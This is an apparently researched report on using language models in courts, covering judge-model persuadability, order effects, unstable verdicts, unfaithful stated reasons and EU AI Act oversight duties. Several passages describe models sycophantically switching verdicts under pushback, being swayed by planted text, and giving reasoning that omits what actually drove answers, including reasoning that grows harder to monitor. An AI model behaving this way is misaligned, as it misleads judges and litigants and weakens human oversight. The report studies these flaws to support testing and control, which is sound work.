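| Judge model | Average persuadability | Strongest advocate's win rate over the weakest | Changed its decision after a one-sided argument | Changed the winner when the order was swapped |
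|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 0.11 | 67% | 7% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, more reasoning | 0.11 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 0.10 | 73% | 11% | 18% |
| DeepSeek chat | 0.19 | 90% | 76% | 16% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 63% | 82% | 58% |

GPT-5-nano has the lowest scores in the first two columns, almost certainly because it cannot compare arguments rather than because it is independent. It changed its decision 82% of the time when given only one side's arguments. The large models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored nearly as low and mostly kept their decisions, which suggests that these reflected a view of the case, though that view could still be a bad one.

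In another version of the test, the conversation included the model's own earlier decision, followed by the same kind of opposing argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then switched its decision 55% of the time instead of 11%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained to be helpful to agree with the user. A judge who asks a chatbot for its view and then objects creates the same situation.

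Sycophancy persists in newer models. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine of them on tasks outside law, such as deciding whether a text is toxic. The study used items on which a model was likely to be unsure. Scripted pushback changed the verdict between 25% and 71% of the time. Where the right answer was known, the changes mostly made the verdicts less accurate. So if a model agrees with a judge only after she has argued with it, its agreement is very weak evidence that she is right.

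### Who goes first

Suttle and Lillis also reran the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. The swap changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge model. GPT-5-nano had the highest rate, close to the 50% expected if verdicts were random. Three of the 20 set-ups significantly favoured the first party and five the second. The other 12 showed no clear preference, but individual verdicts still changed.

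Some of these changes would have happened without the swap, because models don't always give the same verdict when they decide a case again. Suttle and Lillis compare the rates of change with how consistently each model decided the same cases without any arguments to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer in 89% to 92% of those runs, so any two runs would disagree at least 8% to 11% of the time. It changed its verdict about as often after the swap, so its results don't clearly show an effect of order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 95% to 97% of the time but changed 16% to 18% of its verdicts after the swap, which is harder to attribute to chance. Rerunning the same arguments in the *same* order would have been a better comparison for all the models.

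Like the order of arguments, the order of evidence can matter. In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026), changing the order of evidence lowered a simulated court's total score from 5.47 to 5.09, the same drop as when the court could not look up statutes.

### Better law or better writing?

How worrying the main result is depends on why the stronger advocates won. To find out, Suttle and Lillis gave advocates a summary of the lawyers' arguments from the real case. This should narrow the gap if weak advocates lose because they miss good legal points, but make little difference if they lose because of how they write. Persuadability fell in 14 of the 20 set-ups, but only slightly and never significantly.

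They then had GPT-4o argue against a copy of itself, with only one of the two seeing the real arguments, and did the same with GPT-5.1. The copy that saw the arguments won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Only one result was statistically significant on its own, but the same outcome in all eight is unlikely to be luck. GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, seemed to gain more from seeing the arguments.

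A comparison between countries gave weaker evidence. Judge models were mostly more persuadable on American cases than on Irish ones. Suttle and Lillis assume that the models are better at recognising a good American argument because they have more knowledge of American law, but with only five cases from each country, the difference could easily come from the cases themselves. Suttle and Lillis conclude that legal content plays some part in persuasion but can't say how large.

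Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments and picked the one in each pair that they thought more likely to persuade a judge. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models did. Neither rated GPT-4o lowest, although the judge models consistently found it the least persuasive. The models may be responding to something that lawyers don't consider important. But the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, barely more than chance, so their choices are a weak benchmark.

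An experiment with a Polish legal exam points more clearly to the influence of style. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested GPT-4o on marking answers that other models had written, giving it the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. GPT-4o awarded 90 points to the best answer and 85 to a much worse one, and largely overlooked the legal and logical weaknesses that the human examiners had pointed out. GPT-4o is an old model now, and marking an exam isn't the same as deciding a case, but a judge that misses flaws in an argument gives an advantage to whoever writes most smoothly.

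False authority can also persuade models. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, gave models subtly altered passages of European Union law, for example with a different date for when a rule took effect. The models were told they could disregard misleading material but tended to trust it anyway, and larger models were more prone to this. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, found that text planted in case papers also swayed models' verdicts.

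Even legitimate advocacy could change if lawyers knew which model would read their work. The advocate who made more separate points won 59% of the time when a small Qwen model was the judge, but only 43% of the time when Gemini 3 Pro was. The advocates differed in other ways too, so the number of points may not be the cause. A law firm could test this by varying only the number of points in its own drafts, but the tenant probably couldn't.

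### The same question, asked again

James Shull, a judge in Virginia, settled a difficult child custody case by tossing a coin, and the state's Supreme Court removed him from office. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) say they think LLMs do something similar. They summarised 500 US appeals on which the judges had split and asked three models which party should win. They asked each model each question 20 times in identical words, with every setting chosen to minimise randomness.

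Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it received. The test is strict, since one different answer in 20 counts as instability. A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis. In one free speech case, the models had to say whether a restriction went further than necessary, and they answered yes on only some runs. The disagreement resembles that between the real judges, except that it occurs between runs of the same model.

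These models are all out of date, but later tests found the same problem. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) describes a study that ran each task 1,000 times on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The models were 97% to 100% consistent on multiple-choice questions of legal knowledge but only 17% to 61% consistent on complex legal analysis. The figures for complex analysis sound worse than the earlier result, partly because the study required the reasoning to match as well as the outcome. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude 4.6 Opus gave essentially the same marks each time it graded an essay from the Thai bar exam, while the marks from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro still varied.

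Small changes of wording can also change a model's verdict. Sadhu and colleagues reworded a question about human-rights cases without changing its meaning, and five small and mid-sized open models changed between 13.8% and 23.3% of their verdicts. Purushothama and colleagues asked 15 mostly small, older models about 138 invented insurance disputes, wording the question in nine ways. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the model gave both answers at least once. Some of the wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether the model disagrees that the policyholder is *not* covered. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the model answered consistently in only a third of combinations. The researchers warn of "prompt shopping", in which a user rewords the question until the model gives the answer they want. A judge could do this without noticing, by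 rephrasing a question whenever the reply seemed wrong.

Models' verdicts are unstable mostly in hard cases. GPT-5 gave the legally expected answer in all 200 runs of the car-accident experiment, so a good model can be very consistent when the law is clear.

Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer can hide how divided its answers are. If a model favours the landlord in 60% of runs, the majority of 101 runs will favour him about 98% of the time, so the result looks settled even though the model's answers are close to evenly split. It would be more honest to show the judge the 60–40 split, so that she knows the question is close and that she has to answer it herself.

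### Are human judges any better?

Human judges are also open to undue influence. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites studies in which more attractive defendants received milder outcomes and approving one asylum claim made judges less likely to approve the next. The defendant's likeability seems to have influenced the judges in the war-crimes appeal. The outcome also depends on which judge hears the case. According to a study that National Law Review cites, the average sentences of two typical US federal judges in 1986–87 differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months.

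Clients pay a lot for good advocates, presumably because they expect them to make a difference. Nobody knows whether a good advocate sways a human judge more or less than GPT-5.1 sways a model. In a real case, the lawyers can't swap clients and argue it again before a judge who has forgotten the first hearing. Suttle and Lillis leave the comparison with senior lawyers and judges to future research. Posner and Saran write that researchers have learned a good deal about which outside factors influence judges but little about how strongly.

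So the evidence can't show that models are more open to undue influence than judges are. It also doesn't support the popular idea that a machine treats like cases alike. Suttle and Lillis say that whether their models are too persuadable is a political question, since it depends on how people want a justice system to treat those who argue badly. That seems right for the advocate's skill, but much less plausible for the order of the arguments, since nobody would defend that as a reason for one side to win.

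### One flaw in every case

Models show patterns of bias, as human judges do. National Law Review overlooks this when it contrasts human inconsistency, which follows patterns such as fatigue or political views, with a model's inconsistency, which it describes as random noise. Eight of Suttle and Lillis's judge set-ups favoured a position. If a whole court relies on one of these set-ups, its bias affects every case, and no colleague with the opposite bias offsets it.

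Suppose a court's software always puts the landlord's argument first, and the model's bias towards the first argument raises landlords' win rate from 50% to 53%. Over 20,000 cases, landlords would win 600 that they should have lost. Choosing the order at random would stop the software from favouring landlords as a group, but some individual tenants would still lose because their argument came second.

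Adding a second model as a check is of limited use, because models tend to favour the same answers. The three models Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of answers but with the real courts on only 46% to 54%. Similar training may explain this, or the summaries may have favoured one side, which could also happen in a court that uses AI summaries. Outside law, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that two 2026 models agreed on 90% of verdicts on average, and that prompts that changed one type of judge model's verdict usually changed another type's too. Repeating the question doesn't remove a shared or stable mistake either. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, found that some answers stayed the same across runs but were wrong.

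A court can test a model for these flaws before anyone's case depends on it. It can run a thousand old cases with the arguments in both orders, or with a stronger and a weaker advocate swapping sides, and reject a model that does badly. Once the model is in use, the court can keep testing it by running each new case in both orders and telling the judge when the two verdicts differ. On hard cases like those in the experiment, roughly 11% to 18% of verdicts from the large models in the table's first three rows would differ. A court can't test a human judge this way, because the judge would remember the first hearing.

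The tests have to match the way the court will use the model. In *Jagged Judges*, Claude 4.6 Opus was the steadiest of the nine models under meaningless variations, such as random characters in the prompt or a different order of arguments, and changed only 2% of its verdicts. It was also the fourth most persuadable under sustained pressure, at 44%. Results from one set of tasks also predicted results from another poorly, so a housing court could learn little about how a model handles late appeals from a vendor's figures for contract disputes.

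## Whether a model's stated reasons explain its decision

A court can run a thousand old cases through a model and learn that the order of the arguments affects its verdicts, but a tenant who has just lost her appeal has only one ruling to examine. If a model drafted or recommended that ruling, she needs to know whether the stated reasons are the ones that decided her case.

### What reasons are for

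Suppose a court writes that a tenant filed her form on day 31, that the limit is 30 days, and that the statute has no exception for illness. Those reasons let her contest the decision, perhaps by showing that a clerk stamped the wrong date. An appeal court can use them to check whether the judge read the statute correctly. They also guide later cases, since the next tenant who falls ill will know to send a friend with the form. Writing the reasons can also help the judge catch mistakes. A judge about to write that the statute has no exception may look it up and find one.

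In Europe the right to a fair trial includes a right to a reasoned decision. *The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation?* (Hendrickx, 2024) describes how the European Court of Human Rights applies this right. Judges don't have to answer every argument, but they must address those that could change the outcome. The Court has found violations where judges ignored crucial evidence or gave contradictory reasons. Hendrickx adds that unelected judges account for their power by giving reasons.

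The duty to give reasons is only a formal one, so a judge can satisfy it with mistaken reasons, and sometimes just by endorsing the lower court's. Common-law countries have no general duty to give reasons, and juries in criminal trials often give no adequate ones.

Hendrickx starts from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's definition of reason-giving as offering "a justification or explanation for the result reached". A justification shows why the result is right, while an explanation shows what produced it. Readers usually take a judge's reasons to be both, but they can't assume that a model's good justification also explains its decision.

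### A secret method and an inscrutable one

A machine's method of reaching its results is secret if its owner refuses to disclose it, and inscrutable if it is too complicated for anyone to follow even with full access. Courts have more experience with secrecy, and the best-known example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the trial judge received a report with Loomis's three COMPAS scores, all of which indicated a high risk of reoffending. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge cited them anyway when he ruled out probation,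 along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision. He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years of confinement and five of supervision.

Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of the scores because the method was the developer's commercial property. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the judge didn't know how COMPAS had compared Loomis with other people, or even whether those people came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The justices upheld the sentence, holding that judges may consider the scores within limits and that the scores had not determined the outcome because the judge had independent grounds. According to Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, officials must now warn judges that the method is proprietary and that nobody has validated it in Wisconsin. Judges also may not use a score to lengthen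 or shorten a sentence. The warning doesn't give defendants anything they could use to challenge their scores.

Disclosure would have answered much of Loomis's complaint. If the developer had named the comparison group and published its formula, Loomis's lawyers could have recalculated his scores and checked for mistyped entries. Disclosure helps far less with an LLM. Anyone can download an open-weight model and inspect its billions of numbers, but nobody can tell from them why it ruled for one party. A court that uses a closed commercial model faces the developer's secrecy as well, and a contract can help only with the secrecy. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, suggest that courts may need to negotiate safeguards against trade-secret claims before they work with a developer, though the developer might then charge more or withdraw.

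The trial judge in Loomis's case later said that the scores had only corroborated his findings, and that he would have imposed the same sentence without them. He may have been right, but nobody could check, because he couldn't sentence Loomis again without having seen the scores.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it gives the reasons that actually produced the decision. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) takes this distinction from Jacovi and Goldberg. An explanation can have either quality without the other. If a model rejected the tenant's appeal because her name sounded foreign, and said so, its explanation would be faithful but the decision would be unjust. If it cited the deadline instead, the explanation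 would be plausible but not faithful, and she would be worse off because she couldn't see what to object to.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give a more exact definition, with four conditions:

- Each stated step matters to the result. If replacing a step with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged, that step was irrelevant.
- The result depends on the stated steps, and the model didn't choose it on other grounds and argue for it afterwards.
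- The explanation leaves out nothing critical.
- The reasoning is sound by the standards of the field, such as logic or law. Barez and colleagues apply this condition less strictly, since a model can reason badly and report it accurately.

The third condition is the hardest for a court to check. Suppose the tenant did file late, but the model would have excused her if the landlord's lawyer had written less smoothly. Everything the explanation says about the deadline could be true, but the explanation would still be unfaithful because it omits how the lawyer's writing affected the decision.

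The explanation for a decision can come from a different model than the one that made it. Metikoš and van Domselaar describe methods that, without looking inside the original model, change its input slightly, observe how the output changes and build a simpler model that behaves similarly for nearby inputs. These methods can work for one case and fail for the next. Several contradictory explanations may also fit the same model equally well, so a court could choose the one it liked best.

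### The counterfactual test

Researchers can check a model's stated reason with a counterfactual test, in which they change the fact the model cited, keep the rest of the case the same and see whether the decision changes. Suppose a model says it dismissed a tenant's appeal because it was filed on day 31, after a 30-day deadline. If that was the reason, the model should accept an otherwise identical appeal filed on day 29. If it dismisses that one too, lateness probably didn't decide the case.

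The verdict can stay the same even when the stated reason did influence it. If the tenant was late and had also sued the wrong landlord, removing the lateness leaves a good ground for dismissal. The verdict can also change for an unrelated reason, because models sometimes change their answers when somebody rewords the question. Passing the test shows only that lateness mattered. To find an unstated ground, the researcher has to guess what it might be, such as the tenant's nationality, and vary that as well.

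Posner and Saran's two experiments can be read as tests of this kind. In the car-accident case, they changed the court, and with it the applicable rule, and GPT-5's verdict always changed as the law required. GPT-4o did worse on the war-crimes appeal. It mentioned precedent in 99% of its written reasons, although the precedent had only a limited effect on its verdicts. When Posner and Saran prompted it to consider sympathy, that effect disappeared, yet it still cited precedent in 89% of its reasons.

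A judge can cite a precedent to reject it, so the citations alone weren't false. But a reader who took them as a sign that the precedent had influenced the decisions would have been wrong about the second set of rulings, and couldn't have discovered the mistake from how often the precedent was cited.

### Swapping the legal authority

*Cited but Not Consulted*, published in October 2026, applies the test to legal authorities more systematically. Sadhu and colleagues told seven open-weight models, with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, to reason step by step, name the authority they relied on and then give a verdict. An authority was whatever the question asked the model to apply, from a treaty article to a contractual obligation.

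For the human-rights cases, each model received the same facts twice, once with the question of whether the state had violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, and once with the same question about Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. In the researchers' example, staff read a prisoner's private medical letters without his consent. A sensible model would probably find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3, so its verdict should change with the article.

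The table shows how often the verdict changed in each of the four datasets. The ranges cover all the models and authority pairs tested.

| Dataset | What the model decides | What the researchers swapped | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECHR | Whether the state violated an article of the Convention | The article | 31.0–65.5% |
| SCOTUS | Whether a US Supreme Court case belongs to an area of law | The area of law | 30.0–76.7% |
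| ContractNLI | Whether a confidentiality agreement contains an obligation | The obligation | 43.3–50.0% |
| CaseHOLD | Which of five statements gives a court's holding | The name of a cited case, replaced by "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0–21.7% |

The models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers, but the instructions required them to name one and the question usually contained the right one. Most models repeated it in their first sentence. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is close to automatic and is almost no evidence of whether the verdict depends on it.

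The last column overstates the problem, because two authorities can rightly lead to the same result. If the prison treated its inmate properly, it violated neither article, and a model that answered "no violation" both times was correct. The CaseHOLD figures are the least worrying, because replacing the name of a cited case leaves the surrounding passage intact, and a good lawyer could often pick the same statement without the name.

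The cleaner measure uses only cases where the two authorities require different outcomes. A model that answers both versions correctly changes its verdict every time, so the ideal score is 100%. These are the results for the five models evaluated on all three versions of this stricter test.

| Model | Human-rights articles | Areas of law | Contract obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.1% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
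| Qwen3-14B | 51.9% | 36.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.3% | 51.7% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.4% | 46.7% | 63.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Even the best-scoring models gave the same verdict under both authorities in a third of the cases, and each time one of the two verdicts had to be wrong. The scores may slightly overstate performance, since a model that got both versions wrong would also have changed its verdict.

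The test can't distinguish a model that ignored Article 8 from one that considered it but misapplied it, and only the first is strictly a failure of faithfulness. Sadhu and colleagues say that "consulted" is shorthand for how the models behaved, and that they haven't shown what happened inside them. The difference may not matter much to the losing party, because in both cases naming the correct law in the ruling didn't guarantee that the model had applied it correctly.

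The researchers used each model's internal numbers to estimate when it had settled on a verdict, then checked whether it named the authority again afterwards. On the Supreme Court cases, Qwen3-14B always named it again, but changed only 30% of its verdicts when the area of law changed. A model trained specifically for legal reasoning never named it again, but changed 70%. So a reader can't judge how much a verdict depends on an authority by counting how often the model mentions it.

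The samples are small, with about 30 cases for most figures and only 10 to 12 for the contract column in the second table. The margins of error often span 20 percentage points or more, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. Some of the changes after a swap were probably noise, since rewording the human-rights question also altered some verdicts.

The authority swap experiment included no frontier models, and the largest model tested, Llama-3.3-70B, is old. It changed more verdicts than any other model on the Supreme Court cases but did not stand out on the human rights cases. GPT-5's results on the car accident case suggest that the best models' verdicts may depend much more on the law they cite, at least where the rule is clear. Someone should run the authority swap on those models before a court relies on this.

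### Reasoning that readers can't see

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Barez and colleagues collect the evidence against trusting a chain of thought on its own as a record of the decision, although it seems a better record than an opinion written afterwards because the model produces it first.

In one study that Barez and colleagues review, researchers rearranged multiple-choice questions so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on later questions, even when it was wrong. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and their written steps never mentioned the position. In another study, researchers inserted an answer into the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues note the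 criticism that such tests can overstate the problem, but even a moderate rate of unacknowledged influence would matter in court. A judge would want to know, for example, that the model had followed a clerk's note suggesting which side should win.

A simpler example shows that a model can give a false explanation without hiding anything sinister. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to add 36 and 59, it partly used a kind of memorised table for numbers of about that size. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. The answer was right and the method it described would have worked, but the description left out part of what the model had done.

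All of these models are now old, but newer ones aren't necessarily easier to follow. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A model may therefore no longer need its written steps to reach the answer, which makes it riskier to assume that the steps produced it. The finding doesn't prove that the reasoning these models do show is false.

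Researchers often assume that the reasoning steps a model writes out are a true account of how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers about chain-of-thought methods and estimated that 21.7% relied on this assumption. In law and finance, 3 of the 13 papers did, but that is too few to say much about either field. GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts, so the overall figure is also approximate. Barez and colleagues still consider the written steps useful for communication and monitoring, but they want anyone who treats them as an explanation to test them first.

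### Training models to respond to decisive facts

If models' reasons are often unfaithful, developers can try to train them differently. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, did this for Chinese criminal cases, where a court moves from the facts to the statute, then to the charge and the sentence. They first had a larger model write out these four steps for past cases and fine-tuned smaller models on the results. They then used reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. The score was:

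reward = 0.75 × legal accuracy + 0.0625 × completeness + 0.1875 × consistency

Legal accuracy mainly measures whether the statute, charge and sentence match the real judgment. Completeness measures whether all four steps are present. Consistency measures whether the statute fits the facts, the charge fits the statute and the sentence is typical for the charge.

To test the result, people with legal training changed one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury. A model passed a case if its cited statute, charge or sentence shifted in the direction the law requires. The original 7-billion-parameter model passed 43% of cases, the fine-tuned version 61% and the fully trained version 83%.

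The larger model had the real verdict in every case when it wrote its examples. When the researchers let it argue backwards from that verdict, the fully trained version passed only 60% of the time. When they made it write forwards from the facts, the pass rate rose to 83%. A model trained on published judgments may have the same problem, because judges often know the result before they start writing.

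An increase from 43% to 83% is a real improvement in how the model decides, though it still fails to respond to a decisive fact in about one case in six. Kang and colleagues also take the result as evidence that the written reasoning drives the prediction, but the test doesn't quite show this because they edited the facts, which the model reads directly. A changed drug quantity could have altered both the sentence and the written steps without the sentence depending on the steps. A better test would keep the facts fixed, alter a step in the model's reasoning and check whether the sentence changed accordingly. The edited facts were also all obviously relevant in law, so a model could respond correctly to every one of them and still give longer sentences to defendants from a particular province.

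Training can also make explanations worse. El Kacemi and colleagues trained LegalBERT, a small model that classifies legal texts, on European human-rights cases, and added a training term intended to reduce stereotyping. A separate tool marked the words that seemed to matter most to each prediction. With the added term, the marked words alone were less sufficient to reproduce the model's predictions in all five training runs. Accuracy and fairness stayed about the same, so a court that monitored only those measures would have missed the problem.

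### Judges rationalise too

Defenders of AI can reply that nobody holds judges to this standard, and Posner and Saran's data on the war-crimes appeal support them. Each human and AI participant wrote a short paragraph of reasons, and the table shows what those paragraphs contained in the original experiment.

| | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned precedent | 99% | 61% | 63% |
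| Mentioned the statute | 76% | 34% | 46% |
| Mentioned policy | 0% | 16% | 63% |
| Indicated that sympathy played a part | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average length in words | 145 | 93 | 163 |

The judges' reasons were no more faithful than GPT-4o's, and in one respect less faithful. Sympathy affected the judges' votes, but none of them mentioned it. Most cited precedent, which had no detectable effect on their votes. GPT-4o showed no sign of being influenced by sympathy, so its reasons did not seem to omit such an influence. Its reasons also always matched its verdict, whereas three judges voted against their own arguments.

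The judges may have stated their reasons honestly, without knowing that the defendant's character had influenced them. No one can tell which judges it influenced, because each judge saw only one defendant and the effect appears only in the comparison between groups.

Metikoš and van Domselaar report an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that demanding faithful explanations from AI is a double standard. A judge's upbringing or mood may shape her decision without appearing in the judgment. The parties argue about the facts and reasons she gives without asking for a scan of her brain, and on this view they can treat a model's facts and reasons the same way.

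The comparison is a fair warning against idealising judges, but it doesn't justify exempting models from the test. A court can rerun a file on a model with a different defendant, and it makes little sense to give up that check because it can't be done with a judge.

### What an unfaithful explanation can still do

Whether unfaithful reasons are acceptable depends on their purpose. Metikoš and van Domselaar compare several theories of fair procedure and find that the answer differs between them. If people are allowed to contest a decision so that errors can be corrected, an unfaithful explanation is a serious defect, because the losing party may attack a factor that barely affected the outcome. If the purpose is to treat her as a rational person who can take part in the argument, a plausible explanation may be enough. Critics of this second view reply that it could help legitimise a system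 that keeps making the same mistake. For example, a profiling tool that discriminated by ethnicity could come with an explanation that denied it, and the defendant would end up debating something other than the discrimination.

The tenant can still use an unfaithful explanation to correct a visible mistake. If the model wrote that she filed on day 31 and she can prove it was day 29, she should win. But if the model's decision was based on something else, running it again might dismiss her appeal for a different reason, and she would have to start again.

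An appeal court can check the stated argument without access to the model by looking up the statute, reading the cited cases and seeing whether the conclusion follows. But it can't detect a hidden ground this way. If a model excused late filing for 60% of tenants with local names and 40% of those with foreign ones, each refusal could cite the same valid deadline. An appeal judge who read the refusals one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them.

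A model's argument is more likely to expose a hidden reason for its decision in an easy case than in a hard one. In an easy case, only one result has a good argument behind it, so a model that reached the wrong result for a hidden reason would have to defend it with a weak argument, and a careful reader would probably notice. In a hard case, both results have good arguments, and a model can write a sound one for either, as it did in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test. A hidden reason could therefore decide which result the model defends, and the judge would still receive a sound argument.

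This also limits the most natural defence of AI drafts, that the model's reasons become the judge's own once she has read and accepted them. Her ruling does rest on reasons she holds if she worked through the case herself and would have rejected a bad argument. But if she saw only an argument for the landlord, and would have accepted one for the tenant just as readily, the model's choice of argument decided her ruling.

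The reasons can still guide later cases, because later courts apply the reasons written in the judgment, whatever produced them. A lawyer can use them to advise the next tenant if a person, or a model that reliably follows the published rule, will decide her case. The advice is less useful if a model will cite the rule but base its decision on something else.

Of the purposes of giving reasons, disciplining the decision is the most likely to fail with a model. A judge who finds that her written reasons don't hold up can change her mind, but a model that has already settled on a verdict may just produce the best available argument for it. Kang and colleagues' result with the backward-written examples suggests that working forwards from the facts can help. A court could ask for the analysis before the verdict, though it couldn't be sure that the model hadn't decided first.

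### The case for simpler models

Courts could avoid much of this by using models simple enough to inspect. Metikoš and van Domselaar discuss the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's proposal that courts use such models to predict reoffending, instead of opaque ones that need a separate explanation. A simple model might be a list of points for age, earlier convictions and missed hearings. The list is both the method and the explanation, so the explanation can't be unfaithful. With such a list, Loomis could have added up his own score, and a European litigant with a legal right to an explanation could ask specifically for the list.

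Inspectable models may be less accurate, since a complex model can find patterns that a simple one misses. Rudin argues that simple models can predict reoffending as accurately as opaque ones, though they may cost more to develop. That is encouraging for risk scores, but it doesn't apply to drafting or legal argument, because the LLMs used for those tasks depend on very large networks. Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that strictly requiring inspectable models could ban LLMs from legal proceedings altogether.

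A simple model that is less accurate than an opaque one leaves fewer errors only if it helps people correct enough of its mistakes. Suppose a court decides 20,000 late appeals a year. An opaque model gets 5% wrong, or 1,000 cases, and its unfaithful explanations help people who lose get 10% of those corrected, leaving 900. A simple model gets 8% wrong, or 1,600 cases. To leave fewer than 900 errors, it has to help people correct more than about 44% of them. Whether that is realistic depends on who loses. Metikoš and van Domselaar mention the worry that most litigants and their lawyers lack the skill to find faults in an AI system. A tenant can probably check a list of five questions about her appeal, but many people who lose never challenge the decision.

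A court could also combine the two. An LLM would read the file and answer specific questions, such as whether the tenant was in hospital on the deadline and how many days late she filed, linking each answer to the document that supports it. A published rule would then produce the recommendation. The LLM would remain inscrutable, but the tenant could check its answers against the documents and apply the rule herself. The design works best where the questions have factual answers. If the rule asked whether she had "a good reason", the LLM would again be making most of the decision, and it would again be hard to find out why it answered as it did.

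## What the rules require and who answers for errors

A court could link each of a model's answers to a document and let a tenant apply the published rule herself, but almost no law requires this. Existing rules mostly impose broader duties to leave the decision to a human, disclose the use of AI, explain its part in the result and answer for mistakes. Lawmakers and courts largely agree that a human must decide, but they disagree most about disclosure.

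### Keeping the decision human

The most detailed binding rules are in the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that imposes heavier duties on riskier systems. Its high-risk category includes AI intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, watch for automation bias and override the output. Article 26 requires whoever uses the system, such as a court, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties come close to the conditions for effective control, although neither article mentions time for oversight.

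Courts don't have to comply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed these duties because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. It also weakened a duty that already applied. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they need only take measures to support that understanding, with no particular level required.

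These are the current dates for the provisions that matter most to courts.

| Provision of the AI Act | Duty or right | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50(4) | Disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, with exceptions | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86 | Explain the AI's role to a person affected by the decision | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 14 | Build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them | 2 December 2027 |
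| Article 26(2) | Assign oversight to competent people | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(11) | Tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them | 2 December 2027 |

If a system for public authorities is on the market before December 2027 and its design doesn't change significantly, the developer and the court have longer to comply, until 2 August 2030.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), whether a tool is high-risk depends on what its developer intends it for. How a judge uses it is not decisive, and adding a human reviewer does not by itself remove it from the category. The Commission's examples of high-risk tools include those that draft judgments and those that analyse the facts of a case to pick out precedents. Tools for transcription, keyword search or polishing the style of a finished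 judgment are not high-risk.

The Commission would also exempt a tool that compares a judge's own draft with the file and lists facts the draft doesn't address. This seems sensible. In the damp case, such a tool might find the letter on page 212 after the judge had missed it.

Other exemptions are harder to defend. The Commission treats a tool that reconstructs a timeline from the evidence as merely organising the file, although the tool has to choose which events to include. If it left out the day in March when the landlord learned about the damp, the judge could be misled by a system exempt from the oversight duties. All of this could still change, because the guidelines are a draft and even the final version won't be binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

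Relying on the developer's intention also leaves a gap for public chatbots. A judge who pastes a file into ChatGPT and asks for a ruling is using AI in a way the Act classifies as high-risk, but the product wasn't made for courts. Article 25 may partly close this gap, because anyone who gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the developer's duties. However, that article is also postponed until December 2027.

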